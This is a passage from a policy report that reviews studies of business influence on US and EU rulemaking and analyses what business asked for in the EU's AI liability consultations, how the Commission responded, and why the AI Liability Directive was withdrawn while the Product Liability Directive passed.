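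Yackee and Yackee reached the opposite conclusion with a larger sample of over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters had an important influence on the content of final rules and other commenters did not. Business influence also grew as the business share of comments rose. The study of 40 rules that Yackee describes found a strong match between the direction commenters as a whole asked for and the direction the rules moved.

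In the air pollution study, law students read the EPA's own account of the main comments and its replies for each of the 90 rules. Wagner and colleagues report an average of 22 significant issues per rule, 13 of which led to a change in the draft. Most of the changes (83%) weakened the rule, usually by removing a requirement. Rules with more industry comments tended to have more weakening changes, with a correlation of 0.56.

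Several problems weaken these figures as evidence of industry influence. The EPA usually did not say who had made a comment, so the researchers assumed that industry was behind every weakening change. They could not reliably separate large changes from small ones. Pairs of coders also agreed poorly on some measures, especially on changes that favoured public interest groups. The number of changes in industry's favour rose with the number of public interest comments as well, which Wagner and colleagues attribute to comments from both sides increasing together. If so, part of the correlation may exist only because large, contested rules attract more comments and need more corrections.

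Industry submitted 81% of the comments, and 83% of the changes weakened a rule. The comparison is rough because some comments contain more requests than others, but the similar shares are consistent with an agency that gave each comment about the same weight and heard mostly from one side. If that is what happened, recruiting more commenters would be a more sensible remedy than it would be if officials favoured industry.

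In the financial study, Carpenter and colleagues found that, among banks and other companies, comments from wealthier organisations shared more new wording with the final rule. Organisations with more members did no better than those with fewer. Much of the advantage seemed to come from expertise. Each legal citation in a comment was associated with about 14 more words of shared text, while campaign donations and total lobbying spending explained little.

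The most successful comment by this measure came from a law firm acting for the US Chamber of Commerce and other clients. It included a marked-up copy of the SEC's draft rule on whistleblowers, and the SEC adopted several of the edits. But Occupy the SEC, an activist group, also scored highly. It wanted to close a loophole for bank employees' own investments, and the SEC closed it. A group without much money can evidently succeed with a precise technical comment if it has volunteers who can write one.

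However, the measure of success has a serious weakness. It includes text in the preamble, the part of the published rule where the agency explains its reasoning. The agency can repeat a company's argument at length there without giving the company what it asked for.

Other work on finance is divided. Carpenter and colleagues cite a study by Ban and You (2019), which found that lobbying spending appeared to make the SEC more likely to name an organisation in its final rule. They also cite Rashin (2020), who read thousands of comments on SEC rules and found no apparent link between an organisation's resources and the changes it obtained. Both results could be true if money helps an organisation get noticed more than it helps it obtain changes. Libgober (2020) compared requests with the text of financial rules and found that concessions were widespread. These concessions also correlated with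 market outcomes, so at least some of them probably mattered to investors.

### Comments that agencies acknowledge but do not follow

Love (2026), in *Hearing, Not Heeding*, separated attention from concessions more directly by checking whether the binding text changed when an agency cited a comment. The study covered 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. According to Tran and colleagues' summary, about two-thirds of the citations came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies use citations to protect a rule in court while keeping the policy they wanted.

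The result undermines any study that treats a citation as a success. Comments may still be useful, because a third of the citations accompanied a change, and those changes may have been valuable. In the earlier example of a company facing a hundred liability claims, one changed sentence was worth €30 million.

Commenters get small changes more easily than large ones. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?*, a study of economically important rules, found that agencies made a change on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify the language succeeded more than half the time, while requests to change policy succeeded significantly less often. Agencies replied at length to comments about their legal powers, but rarely changed the policy in response. This again fits Love's explanation.

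Newer studies use language models to examine individual provisions. *DOCKET* (2026), a test set for AI tools that comment on draft rules, used a model to compare 1,000 comments with provisions that the agency had changed or added. The agency had adopted wording from the comment in 13.8% of the pairs, addressed the concern in its own words in 15.8%, and rejected the suggestion in 35.4%. The remaining pairs shared only a topic. A human check confirmed 80% of the cases of borrowed wording. The success rate for an ordinary comment is probably lower, since the sample contained only provisions that had changed.

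Fan and Yao asked whether comments predict which provisions change. They studied 70,075 comments on 36 EPA rulemakings from 2010 to 2022 and used software to split the proposed rules into separate obligations, such as deadlines, thresholds and exemptions. Commenters addressed only 684 of the 12,243 obligations. The EPA revised 69.0% of the obligations that at least five commenters addressed and 51.5% of the others. Most revisions were to obligations that no commenter addressed.

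The difference of 17.5 percentage points may arise because some rules attract many comments and also change a lot. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rulemaking, the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for heavily discussed ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 2.87, which includes both no effect and a large one.

They also found that the EPA revised obligations with at least one opponent about as often as those with at least one supporter (62.3% versus 68.3%). They take this as evidence against the idea that agencies simply follow the balance of opinion. The test isn't decisive, because an obligation could have both opponents and supporters, and the analysis recorded whether the text changed but not which side the change favoured.

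Their data also provide little evidence about business in particular. More than half of the comments in the full EPA collection had content only in attachments, which many organisations use. The researchers recovered 1,634 of these for the analysis. They had to guess from the title whether a comment came from an organisation or an individual. Under a stricter rule for guessing, organisations were the majority of commenters on only 4 of 111 heavily discussed obligations, too few for a useful comparison.

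Campaigns that produce thousands of near-identical letters have little measurable influence on final rules, according to Tran and colleagues, who cite a study of the EPA's responses to such campaigns by Balla and colleagues (2022). The groups that organise the letters usually send a technical comment as well, so a group may succeed even if its letters do not. The letters might also help by attracting support from politicians. In *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, coalitions did better when they mobilised more members of Congress. But members sided disproportionately with coalitions led by business and other private interests, even though public interest coalitions ran most of the campaigns.

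This seems to conflict with Kinnard's finding that powerful members of Congress got no special treatment from the SEC, but the two studies measure different things. An agency may learn more about its political risks from a letter signed by twenty ordinary members than from a letter signed by one committee chair.

### Influence before a proposal is published

In the pollution study, Wagner and colleagues also counted the contacts that the EPA had logged before it published each proposal, which averaged 178 per rule. Industry averaged 84 informal contacts per rule, including meetings, calls and letters, and another 86 written exchanges in response to formal requests for information. State regulators averaged 9 informal contacts. Public interest groups averaged 0.7, so industry had about 120 times as many.

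The EPA did not have to log these contacts, so the true numbers were probably higher. Some of the imbalance was unavoidable, because the law required the agency to base its limits on the best pollution controls already in use, and the companies knew how those worked. But the contacts also gave companies a chance to frame the rule. Wagner and colleagues quote a corporate official whose team spent about nine months writing a 300-page draft regulation, with supporting data, before the agency had really started. The official said it had "a tremendous impact", but there is no earlier government draft to check this against.

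Research on the US Department of Transportation supports the same conclusion. It covered 36 rules for which the department had asked for comments before drafting anything. According to Yackee, who took part in the research, early commenters appeared to affect the proposals' content and helped to stop some unwanted rules. A later survey found signs that private conversations with officials had similar effects.

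When an agency abandons a rule, researchers have no final text to compare with the draft. The Regulatory Review's *Business Intimidation in the Rulemaking Process* describes research on how lobbying can intimidate agencies, which may also be hard to detect through the usual comparison of proposed and final rules. For example, an agency that expects a lawsuit may propose a weak rule that business groups barely criticise. If the draft and the final rule both scored 3 on the 0–10 scale, the study would record no influence.

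Companies get another chance during the White House's review of the final version, when outside groups can lobby its officials. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules that went through such reviews. Rules were more likely to change when groups had lobbied, including when only business groups had, but not when only public interest groups had. Again, companies may have chosen to lobby on rules that the White House was already inclined to weaken.

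### Why business often loses in Europe

European studies usually follow a proposal through the Commission, Parliament and Council, and some find little or no advantage for business. In *Lobbying in the European Union*, Klüver (2013) used text-analysis software to compare the positions of 2,696 interest groups with the outcomes of 56 policy proposals. Groups did better when their side as a whole had more information to offer, more economic power and more support from citizens. This suggests that a company's own lobbying budget matters less than the number and strength of the others on its side.

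Bunea (2013) compared, issue by issue, what groups requested in consultations on EU environmental policy with what the Commission then proposed. Groups with positions near the middle of the range tended to do better. This result is hard to interpret as influence, because a compromise will usually be closer to moderate groups' positions even if nobody reads their submissions. In the earlier example, a group that asked for 4 would have had a perfect score.

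Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest Group Success in the European Union*, found that business did worse than citizen groups, based on 70 laws that the Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010 and the positions of more than 1,000 groups. Many of the proposals increased regulation, with support from the Commission and Parliament, and business often tried to keep the existing law. Business did less badly on proposals that caused little conflict.

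The study measured success by comparing the final law with the law that would have continued to apply without it, whereas most US studies use the agency's draft as the baseline. This choice can reverse the result. Suppose existing liability law scores 2, the Commission proposes 7 and the final directive scores 5. Business, which wants to stay at 2, has gained 2 points relative to the proposal but lost 3 relative to existing law. It can't win on the second measure, because its best available outcome is no change.

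Both descriptions are accurate, but they are useful for different questions. A company assessing whether its lobbying was worthwhile should compare the directive with the proposal, or preferably with what would have passed without its lobbying, while a victim assessing whether her position has improved should compare the directive with existing law.

### Why the findings conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers examine different stages of rulemaking. Golden looked at changes made after a proposed rule was published and found few large ones. If companies win their main arguments earlier, as the contacts at the EPA suggest they might, they will use the comment period for details, and a study of that period will find many small victories. Public interest groups may use the same period to object to the whole approach. Wagner and colleagues note that an agency has a practical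 reason to reject these objections, since a fundamental change could require it to publish a new proposal and take comments again.

Public attention probably matters too, because it can bring opponents and politicians into a dispute. But it does not always reduce business influence, since the subject may remain so technical that few of them can write a useful comment. Yackee cites research finding that fewer types of participants took part in financial rulemaking as the rules became more complex. When Congress had given an agency clear instructions, the agency also responded less to interest groups, perhaps because it had less freedom to do so.

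Results also differ depending on whether business is united and whether anyone opposes it. Haeder and Yackee expected lobbying to have the most effect when groups agreed, and their finding about rules that only business lobbied on is consistent with this. Carpenter and colleagues describe a case in which companies disagreed. When the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, wrote rules on debit card fees, small banks asked it to make card networks keep separate, higher rates for them. The Federal Reserve, which had met individually with several large banks but no small ones, did not adopt the proposal. A study that counted all banks as "business" would miss the small banks' loss.

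AI developers and their business customers could jointly ask for a cap on damages, even if they disagree about which of them should pay. If trial lawyers and consumer groups didn't oppose the cap, these would be the conditions in which US studies most often find that business gets its way.

Yackee found that business participated heavily in the 36 transportation rules and appeared to influence some outcomes without dominating them. State and local officials also commented, which may have kept the department from relying on industry for all its information.

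Finally, researchers' choice of cases affects their findings. The pollution rules were technical and expensive for particular industries, and Congress had required the EPA to write them. Fan and Yao deliberately included dockets that had attracted a lot of attention, and the Dodd-Frank rules came after a financial crisis. None of these samples represents ordinary rules or includes many rules about who compensates whom.

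All of them also leave out rules the public had no chance to comment on. *Access Denied* (Minovi and Choiniere, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, covers six US science agencies during the first six months of the second Trump administration. The agencies issued 182 of roughly 600 final rules without notice and comment.

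## What business asked for in Europe's AI liability consultations

Most studies of comments compare a draft rule with the final one, and few of those rules concern liability. In its consultations on AI, the European Commission asked companies, citizens and consumer groups the same questions about individual liability measures before publishing any legal text. It then counted the answers and explained its choices in the impact assessment for the AI Liability Directive (AILD). These records show what business wanted and how officials responded, but there is no earlier draft against which to measure changes.

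### Support for regulation in 2020

Between February and June 2020, the Commission received 1,216 contributions to its consultation on the White Paper on AI, a discussion document about possible safety and liability rules. In *AI Regulation in the European Union*, Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023) excluded those from private citizens, unidentified respondents and organisations outside the EU, which left 505. Businesses and their associations sent 201 of these, and the rest came from universities, non-governmental organisations (NGOs), trade unions and public authorities.

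The researchers expected business to worry less about AI than other groups did, and to want laxer rules. They expected both differences to be larger in countries with a strong commercial AI sector, where companies have more to gain from a European market and other groups have probably seen more of AI's harms.

Respondents had rated items from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). The researchers averaged each respondent's answers to six questions about concerns, such as danger to safety or difficulty in getting compensation. They did the same for six about mandatory requirements, such as human oversight and clear liability and safety rules.

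| Group | Concern about AI | Support for mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other | 4.57 | 4.76 |

These scores are predictions from a regression. It covers a little over 400 responses because some respondents skipped questions. The results supported all four expectations. Businesses in the countries with the strongest AI sectors scored about 0.3 points lower on both measures than those in the countries with the weakest. Technology companies seemed less concerned than other businesses, though that difference could be due to chance, and they wanted similarly strict rules. The gap between business and other groups remained when Tallberg and colleagues analysed each question separately, compared respondents within the same country, or left out organisations based in Belgium, where many lobby groups have offices.

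The averages are weak evidence of views on liability, however. Only one of the six questions on requirements mentioned it, and a company might rate clear liability rules as very important because it wanted a clear limit on what it could owe. Most other groups also scored close to 5, so the scale could not show how much further they wanted to go. The study covers only organisations that chose to respond, and it did not examine whether they got what they asked for.

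Respondents divided more sharply on a question about liability alone. According to the European Commission, 63% of all respondents wanted national liability rules adapted for some or all uses of AI, but the share was 72% among citizens and only 45% among companies. Companies could evidently support regulation in general but oppose changes to the rules under which people might sue them. In a submission that Tallberg and colleagues quote, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, wrote that strict liability would have "a chilling effect on innovation".

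In June 2020, the Commission also held twelve online meetings with 170 participants, most of them from the technology industry. Several participants said that strict liability would require compulsory insurance and caps on damages, because insurers could not otherwise calculate the cover. Medical technology companies supported caps in their own field. Car industry representatives doubted that the EU should set them, since countries calculate damages differently. Consumer representatives rejected any caps or defences.

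### Whether business accepted that victims had a problem

The Commission's main consultation on liability ran from 18 October 2021 to 10 January 2022. It covered the existing PLD and possible new rules for AI. The AI part received 233 responses, of which 63 came from business associations, 29 from companies, 95 from individuals and 7 from consumer organisations. Business supplied about 39% of the responses, far below its 81% share of comments in the American study of air pollution rules. But in these figures an association representing thousands of companies counts the same as one citizen, and the 70 position papers that respondents sent separately are left out.

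Business respondents were divided on whether AI could make a victim's claim harder to prove. For systems whose workings are hard to explain, 41% agreed that victims could have difficulty proving fault or causation, and 28% disagreed. For highly autonomous systems, 36% agreed that it could be hard to link damage to something a person did or failed to do, and 45% disagreed.

The next question was whether these difficulties might leave victims of AI less protected than other victims. In its annex on the consultation, the European Commission reported the answers from business in two incompatible ways. In one passage, 54% of business respondents (45 of 85) agreed and 26% disagreed. A few pages later, the figures are reversed, with 54% disagreeing and 26% agreeing.

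The overall totals fit the second version better. Across all groups, 139 respondents agreed, including 74 citizens. If another 45 were business respondents, only 20 would be left for all other groups. But consumer organisations, NGOs, research institutions and ministries together had about 36 respondents, and 84% of those who answered agreed, or about 30. Most business respondents therefore probably denied that AI victims would be worse off, so quoting the first passage would credit them with an important concession they did not make.

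The Commission makes other mistakes of this kind. On one question about businesses that use AI systems, described below, it again reports the answers from business in two opposite ways. On a similar question about the companies that provide the systems, it counts 114 supporters, but the figures for separate groups add up to at least 134. It is consistent about the largest business majorities, those against strict liability and against shifting the burden of proof.

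### The answers on each lever

The table shows the percentages of respondents for and against each measure. The rest were neutral or had no opinion. The organisations are consumer groups, NGOs and research institutions.

| Measure | Business for / against | Citizens for | Organisations for | What the Commission chose in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant must disclose technical information | 33% / 31% | 87% | 94% | Yes, for high-risk systems |
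| Court draws an inference if the defendant refuses | 22% / 63% | 84% | 68% | Yes, as a rebuttable presumption |
| Court presumes causation if the AI provider broke safety duties | 30% / 42% | 90% | 81% | Yes, as a rebuttable presumption |
| Same presumption for a business using the AI | 35% / 29% (also reported the other way round) | 59% | 65% | Yes, as a rebuttable presumption |
| Burden of proof shifts on how an opaque system worked | 24% / 63% | 88% | 91% | No, a rebuttable presumption instead |
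| Strict liability for risky uses, as a minimum standard | 14% / 70% | 54% | 70% | Deferred to a later review |
| Strict liability for risky uses, fully harmonised | 33% / 42% | 77% | 55% | Deferred to a later review |
| EU rules on compensation for immaterial harm | 23% / 63% | "Clear support", no figure | "Clear support", no figure | No, left to national law |

Businesses were almost evenly divided on a duty to disclose information, and some feared for their intellectual property. The Commission promised to take this concern into account. It kept the duty but limited it to information that the AI Act, the EU's main safety law for AI, would already require the providers and users of high-risk systems to record, and it told courts to protect trade secrets.

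Businesses lost more clearly on the rule for defendants who refuse to disclose evidence. In the earlier example of a street-cleaning robot, a parent might ask the cleaning company for data showing whether the robot's sensors were clean. If the company refused, the court would presume they were dirty. The company could still avoid liability by proving that the sensors were clean or that dirty sensors did not cause the accident. Of the 86 business respondents, 54 opposed such a rule, but the Commission proposed it anyway.

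**Burden of proof.** Business also failed to block the presumption that a provider's breach of its safety duties caused the damage, although opposition was weaker. The Commission limited the presumption to duties meant to prevent that kind of harm. It sided with business in rejecting the European Parliament's request to reverse the burden of proof.

The European Commission used the answers to one question for two purposes. The question was whether the burden of proof should shift to the defendant when a victim would otherwise have to show how an opaque system worked. The Commission counted the citizens and organisations in favour as supporters of an "alleviation" of the burden, which it then proposed in a milder form. It counted the businesses against as opponents of a "shift", which it rejected. Businesses that oppose a shift on one point would presumably also oppose a complete reversal,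 so this use of their answers is fair. But the 88% of citizens in favour supported something stronger than a rebuttable presumption, and their answers don't show that they would have accepted less.

Medical technology companies obtained a narrower concession. In an earlier round of feedback in 2021, they argued that doctors should be responsible for decisions made with AI support in healthcare, because doctors make the final decisions. The Commission's presumption about how a system produced its output would not apply where AI only advises a person. The Commission wrote that the companies' feedback had confirmed its own analysis, so they may have agreed with the Commission rather than influenced it.

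Business opposition to strict liability depended heavily on whether EU countries could set stricter rules than the European one. Of 84 business respondents, 59 opposed a minimum standard, which would let countries keep or add stricter rules, while 35 opposed full harmonisation, which would not. Many businesses apparently disliked the prospect of 27 different regimes at least as much as strict liability itself. Consumer organisations preferred a minimum standard, which four of the seven supported, and none supported full harmonisation.

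Most business respondents wanted the Commission to defer strict liability, and it did. But it chose minimum harmonisation for the rest of the directive, because it expected national governments to resist losing rules that were more generous to claimants. Companies operating in several countries would therefore still have faced different burdens of proof.

Business opposed EU rules on compensation for immaterial harm, such as pain or damage to reputation, by 52 to 19. It opposed compensation for data loss with no verifiable economic cost by 63 to 10. The Commission left both matters to national law, reasoning that someone defamed by an AI system should not have a claim that someone defamed by a newspaper lacks.

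In the first section's invented example, a presumption of causation raised the expected payment on a €1 million loss from €200,000 to €500,000, and strict liability raised it to €900,000. The Commission chose the presumption, which in that example would cost a company €300,000 more per claim than existing law and €400,000 less than strict liability. The saving over strict liability applies only to the few risky technologies that strict liability would have covered.

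### Small firms and the case for European rules

Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) were more favourable to liability than business as a whole. Almost all of the nine that responded individually supported harmonised strict liability and the measures to ease the burden of proof. Associations that mainly represent SMEs were about evenly split on strict liability. In the 2020 consultation, 60% of SMEs had wanted national liability rules adapted, compared with 45% of companies overall.

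One likely reason is that a small firm can itself be harmed by AI. If a delivery robot wrecks a shop's stock, the shopkeeper has to prove a case against a company that knows far more about the robot. At one of the 2020 meetings, an organisation representing businesses, particularly SMEs, asked for the burden of proof to be reversed for companies that suffer harm as well as for consumers. But a start-up association warned that strict liability could stifle innovation. Nine firms are far too few to represent Europe's small businesses, and those that answer a long questionnaire on liability may be unusual.

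Business was also less hostile to European legislation than its answers on individual measures suggest. The Commission asked respondents to rank eight options. Among business respondents, 51% gave first place to an option that would adapt both national liability rules and the PLD, 17% wanted changes only to the PLD, and 32% preferred no EU action. The Commission correctly described the first group as the largest, but that group combines six different options, so the figure does not show which of them business respondents preferred.

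Fear of diverging national laws probably explains part of this support. 54% of business respondents expected at least moderate extra costs, such as legal advice and insurance, if countries adapted their rules separately. A company that expected these costs could, without contradiction, prefer one European rule to many national ones and oppose every measure that would help a victim sue.

### What the position papers asked for

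The main trade associations were more opposed to legislative change than the average business respondent to the survey. *Civil liability* (2022), from AmCham EU, the association of American companies in Europe, argued that AI liability required neither a revised Product Liability Directive (PLD) nor a new law. Only about a third of business respondents had chosen "no EU action" as their first preference.

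BusinessEurope, the European employers' federation, was more open to compromise. In *Adapting liability rules to the digital age and artificial intelligence*, it asked that any separate AI rules rest on solid evidence and apply only to specific, high-risk uses. It wanted the PLD to remain based on physical products, and compensation to cover only physical and property damage.

CCIA Europe, the European office of the technology association quoted above, opposed treating stand-alone software and AI systems as products, and warned that strict liability for updates would discourage companies from maintaining their software. It also opposed compensation for psychological harm, which it considered unpredictable and hard to measure, and said that reversing the burden of proof could encourage fraudulent claims. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, had raised concerns about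 the cost and availability of insurance.

The associations also disputed the need for reform. CCIA Europe said there was no real-world evidence that existing law prevented consumers from getting compensation for damage caused by digital products. BusinessEurope argued that most product liability cases ended in friendly settlements and that evidence had not been an obstacle. These arguments have limited force for AI systems that were not yet on the market. Looking at settlements also leaves out people who never made a claim because they did not expect to be able to prove it.

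BEUC (2021), a federation of European consumer organisations, started from the opposite assumption in its feedback on the Commission's plans, saying that liability rules should both compensate consumers and give traders a reason to prevent harm. It sent a further paper, *Adapting civil liability rules to the new digital technologies* (2022), with its consultation response. In *EU liability rules to be modernised but contain AI services blind spot* (2022), BEUC welcomed some progress in the Commission's published proposals but called them too weak for services that use AI. According to The Irish Times' *Consumer body seeks stronger liability rules for AI* (2022), BEUC argued that the complexity of AI would make it practically impossible for consumers to get compensation.

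A useful check on both sides comes from the European Law Institute (ELI), an independent non-profit body that studies and recommends legal reforms. Its response had no obvious commercial motive, although the EU had helped to fund it. Koch, Borghetti and colleagues (2022), in *ELI Response to the Public Consultation on Civil Liability*, agreed with business on several points:

- The EU should generally leave the definition of compensable harm to its member states, whose laws differ too much for a special AI rule to fit.
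- Strict liability might suit a few inherently dangerous systems, but a system would not qualify just because the AI Act classed it as high-risk.
- Legislators should be cautious about reversing the burden of proving causation, since whatever is hard for the victim to prove may be equally hard for the defendant to disprove.

They also asked why someone hit by a self-driving car should find it easier to get compensation than someone hit by an ordinary one. They accepted there might be good reasons but wanted the EU to explain them.

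On other points, Koch and colleagues were much closer to consumer groups. They wanted the PLD to cover software, and suggested that if a defendant failed to produce data, a court could presume the data would have helped the victim. They also proposed that, for some uses of AI, the court should presume a breach of the duty of care unless the defendant proved it had taken all reasonable precautions. They compared this with the liability of animal keepers in many European countries, who know that their animals may behave unpredictably and often have to prove that they took proper care. Their proposal went further than the Commission's, under which the victim would usually still have to prove fault.

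Independent lawyers recommended the same approach to types of harm as the Commission chose, for reasons unrelated to company costs, which weakens the case that business influence explains the Commission's decision. The Commission also rejected one of the technology industry's main requests when it proposed strict product liability for software producers, including makers of AI systems.

### Why the Commission deferred strict liability

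In explaining its preferred option, the European Commission wrote that "a clear majority of business stakeholders opposed strict liability". It gave this as a reason for waiting, followed by the immature insurance market and the lack of data on AI risks. It added that any later strict liability rule could be designed to address business concerns. This is unusually direct evidence that officials considered business opposition, but it does not show that the opposition decided the matter.

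The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the Commission's draft impact assessments, gave the AI liability draft a verdict of "positive with reservations" in the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2022). The Board asked why business was less positive than other groups and whether officials had taken those views into account. It also asked why the draft did not consider the Parliament's reversed burden of proof as an option, and wanted a clearer justification for not choosing strict liability.

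The Commission had therefore already decided against both measures when the Board read the draft, and it expanded its reasons afterwards. The Board's questions probably account for some of the prominence of business opposition in the published version. A researcher looking for signs of business influence would find more in that version than in the draft, even though the Commission's decision had not changed.

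The Commission's own comparison of the options gives different reasons. It scored each option from −5 to +5 on six criteria. The chosen option, easier proof now with a later review of strict liability, received 4 on every criterion, for a total of 24. Immediate strict liability received 21, because it lost a point on each of three criteria:

- **Legal certainty:** nobody could yet define precisely which AI systems the rule should cover.
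- **Coherence:** a company using AI might face strict liability while a competitor doing the same work without AI did not.
- **Proportionality:** easier proof might turn out to be enough.

Both options scored 4 for efficiency, so cost to business did not differentiate them. The Commission estimated that making claims easier to prove would add €5.35 million to €16.1 million a year to liability insurance premiums across the EU. Adding limited strict liability would bring the increase to between €8.89 million and €26.82 million, roughly €3.5 million to €10.7 million more. Total premiums were about €42 billion. The estimates are very uncertain because they rest on assumed increases of 15% and 25% in the premiums for AI risks, but they hardly support the claim that strict liability would have been ruinous.

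How the options changed is better evidence of business influence. A 2021 consultancy study for the European Commission assumed that easier proof would be combined with some strict liability, and concluded that the combination would improve legal certainty. It did not assess easier proof on its own. The Commission later added that option, and said its options had evolved because of the study, the public consultation and further discussions with stakeholders. Strict liability, which was part of the package studied in 2021, was left for later review after the consultation in which business opposed it.

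National governments may have mattered as much as business did. At a workshop in February 2022, most took no firm position, but one advised the Commission to reassess strict liability after AI products had come into use. In their consultation responses, two had opposed harmonising it. The Commission needed the Council's agreement to pass any directive, so it would have had good reason to avoid a fight with governments even if every company had supported strict liability.

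Missing data could also plausibly explain why the Commission acted on rules about proof but waited on strict liability, although it had no court cases to rely on for either. A strict liability rule has to list the technologies it covers, and the Commission could not easily write that list for products that were not yet on sale. A judge can apply a presumption about causation without such a list, to whatever system caused the damage.

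One of the Commission's reasons for waiting, a lack of accident data, came partly from insurers' complaints. But the insurers' trade association also said that general liability policies already covered much of the damage AI might cause. Both statements can be true, since insurers can choose which risks to accept when insurance is voluntary but have less freedom when it is compulsory. Both also suited companies that preferred to keep insurance voluntary.

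In one place, the Commission read too much into the business answers. It wrote that they pointed clearly to its staged approach as the option "most representative of the views of the market". It based this partly on a question about whether defendants facing easier claims would probably be insured. About 31% of business respondents agreed, 11% disagreed and 31% were neutral. The questionnaire had not offered the staged approach as an option.

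The Commission kept the inference from a refusal to disclose, even though 63% of business respondents opposed it, so business opposition alone did not decide the matter. The Commission deferred strict liability, which business also opposed, but on that measure governments were cautious and the information was poor. Business opposition most likely made it easier to postpone a measure that already had other problems. It probably mattered less for types of harm, where the ELI and some governments gave the same advice as business. Internal drafts from before January 2022 would be a better test, because they would show whether officials had intended to propose strict liability before they read the responses.

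## Why one European liability law passed and the other was withdrawn

On 28 September 2022, the European Commission published two proposals on liability. The new Product Liability Directive (PLD) became law in 2024, although trade associations had opposed several of its main changes. Neither the full Parliament nor the Council voted on the AI Liability Directive (AILD). On 11 February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, thirteen days after twelve trade associations had asked it to do so.

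A company that wants to shape a law needs its wording to survive the Commission, the Parliament and the Council, and opponents can try to remove it at each stage. Blocking a law is easier because all three have to cooperate to pass it. In the Council, proposals like these need votes from at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Four or more governments with just over 35% of the population can therefore block one. Business often loses in Brussels when it defends existing law, but it got the outcome it wanted when it did so against the AI Liability Directive (AILD).

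### What industry obtained in the Product Liability Directive

The directive covers software however the customer receives it, including the stand-alone software that the associations had wanted to exclude. It leaves out only free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the maker is outside the EU, the victim can usually sue the importer or the maker's EU representative. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *EU’s New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* (2024) said the aim was to ensure that there is always a business in the EU to hold liable.

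CCIA Europe also failed to keep psychological harm out of the law. The law covers such harm only if it is medically recognised, which partly addresses CCIA Europe's objection. But the Commission's 2022 proposal already included that condition, so lobbying during the negotiations cannot explain it.

Companies did better on evidence. They had feared a reversed burden of proof, but the directive contains rebuttable presumptions instead. The Commission's proposal would have required only defendants to disclose evidence. Parliament and the Council added a matching duty for claimants, so a company sued over a faulty health app can ask for the user's records if it shows that it needs them for its defence. The development-risk defence also survived, but a government may remove it for particular types of product if it can justify this in the public interest.

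Industry lost on what the law covers but kept some protection in how courts decide claims, so neither side clearly won. Most of that protection was already in the Commission's first draft, so the final text doesn't show how much of it the associations obtained.

Governments had a reason to finish the PLD that did not apply to the AILD. The EU had had a product liability law since 1985, and if talks on revising it had failed, courts would have kept applying rules written for physical goods. The Council of the EU (2024) described the revision as giving claimants the same protection whatever the technology, and businesses more legal certainty. The AILD would have changed how national courts handle ordinary fault-based claims, an area of law that governments had mostly kept under national control.

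### What the AI Liability Directive would have done

*When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* (Nannini, 2025) describes the AILD's two main provisions in detail. Article 3 would have let a person considering a lawsuit ask a court to order the company that provided or used a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence about it, if she presented enough facts to make her claim plausible. The presumption against a defendant that refused to disclose would have applied only once a lawsuit had begun.

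Article 4 dealt with causation. The claimant would have had to prove that the defendant was at fault, show that the fault had probably influenced what the AI system did, and prove that the system's output, or its failure to produce one, caused the damage. The court would then have presumed that the fault led to the output or failure. The claimant would still have had to prove the rest of the case.

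Suppose a claimant has a 60% chance of proving fault, a 40% chance of proving that the fault affected the output, and an 80% chance of proving that the output caused her injury. Her chance of winning is about 19% (0.6 × 0.4 × 0.8). If the presumption raises the second figure to 90%, her chance of winning rises to about 43%, which adds €240,000 to the expected value of a €1 million claim. These figures are invented, and the gain would be much smaller in a country where judges already infer causation readily.

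Several exceptions would have narrowed the presumption of causation. For a high-risk system, it would not apply if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove causation. For other systems, it would apply only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove.

The AI Liability Directive would have covered claims that the Product Liability Directive leaves out, such as those over discrimination or against a business that uses another company's AI system. In April 2025, civil society groups cited both gaps in CDT's *Open Letter to the European Commission* (2025). They wanted any replacement to include liability without fault, because they thought most victims could not prove fault even with help.

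According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, work on the AI Liability Directive (AILD) stopped until the EU had adopted the AI Act. The Commission sent an updated text in July 2024. In September, Parliament's research service published a study proposing to extend the AILD to general-purpose AI and other software, and to combine fault-based with strict liability. The study also recommended turning the directive into a regulation, which would apply in every member state without national laws to implement it.

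The delay probably hurt the AILD's chances. By the time talks resumed, the PLD was nearly finished, which made a second law look less necessary. The study also gave companies more to worry about, because a proposal that mainly eased the burden of proof might now be expanded into a general law on software liability.

### What governments objected to

In October 2024, the Council of the European Union circulated comments from 14 governments. Some wanted less than the Commission had proposed, and others thought the proposal offered victims too little.

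| Government | Main comment |
|---|---|
| France | National law already copes, the text is too complex, and talks should not resume |
| Czechia | It is difficult to judge whether the rules are necessary without experience of real cases |
| Denmark | The directive should cover only high-risk systems |
| Italy | The presumption is acceptable only if it does not become strict liability in disguise |
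| Austria | The relief for victims is minimal and may add little to the PLD |
| Belgium | The system is too complicated for victims, and should also cover harm caused by people following an AI system's advice |
| Netherlands | The conditions would make proof harder for Dutch claimants |
| Poland | Victims of lower-risk systems might get too little protection |
| Latvia | The EU should consider strict liability, particularly for prohibited AI systems |
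| Croatia | The proposed presumption is acceptable |

The Dutch government gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that bumps into a baby's chair. The software may have failed to recognise the chair, or it may have recognised it but the steering failed. To use the presumption, the parent would have to prove that the software was responsible, which is close to the problem the directive was supposed to solve. The government supported the directive's aims and suggested workshops on concrete cases before any redrafting.

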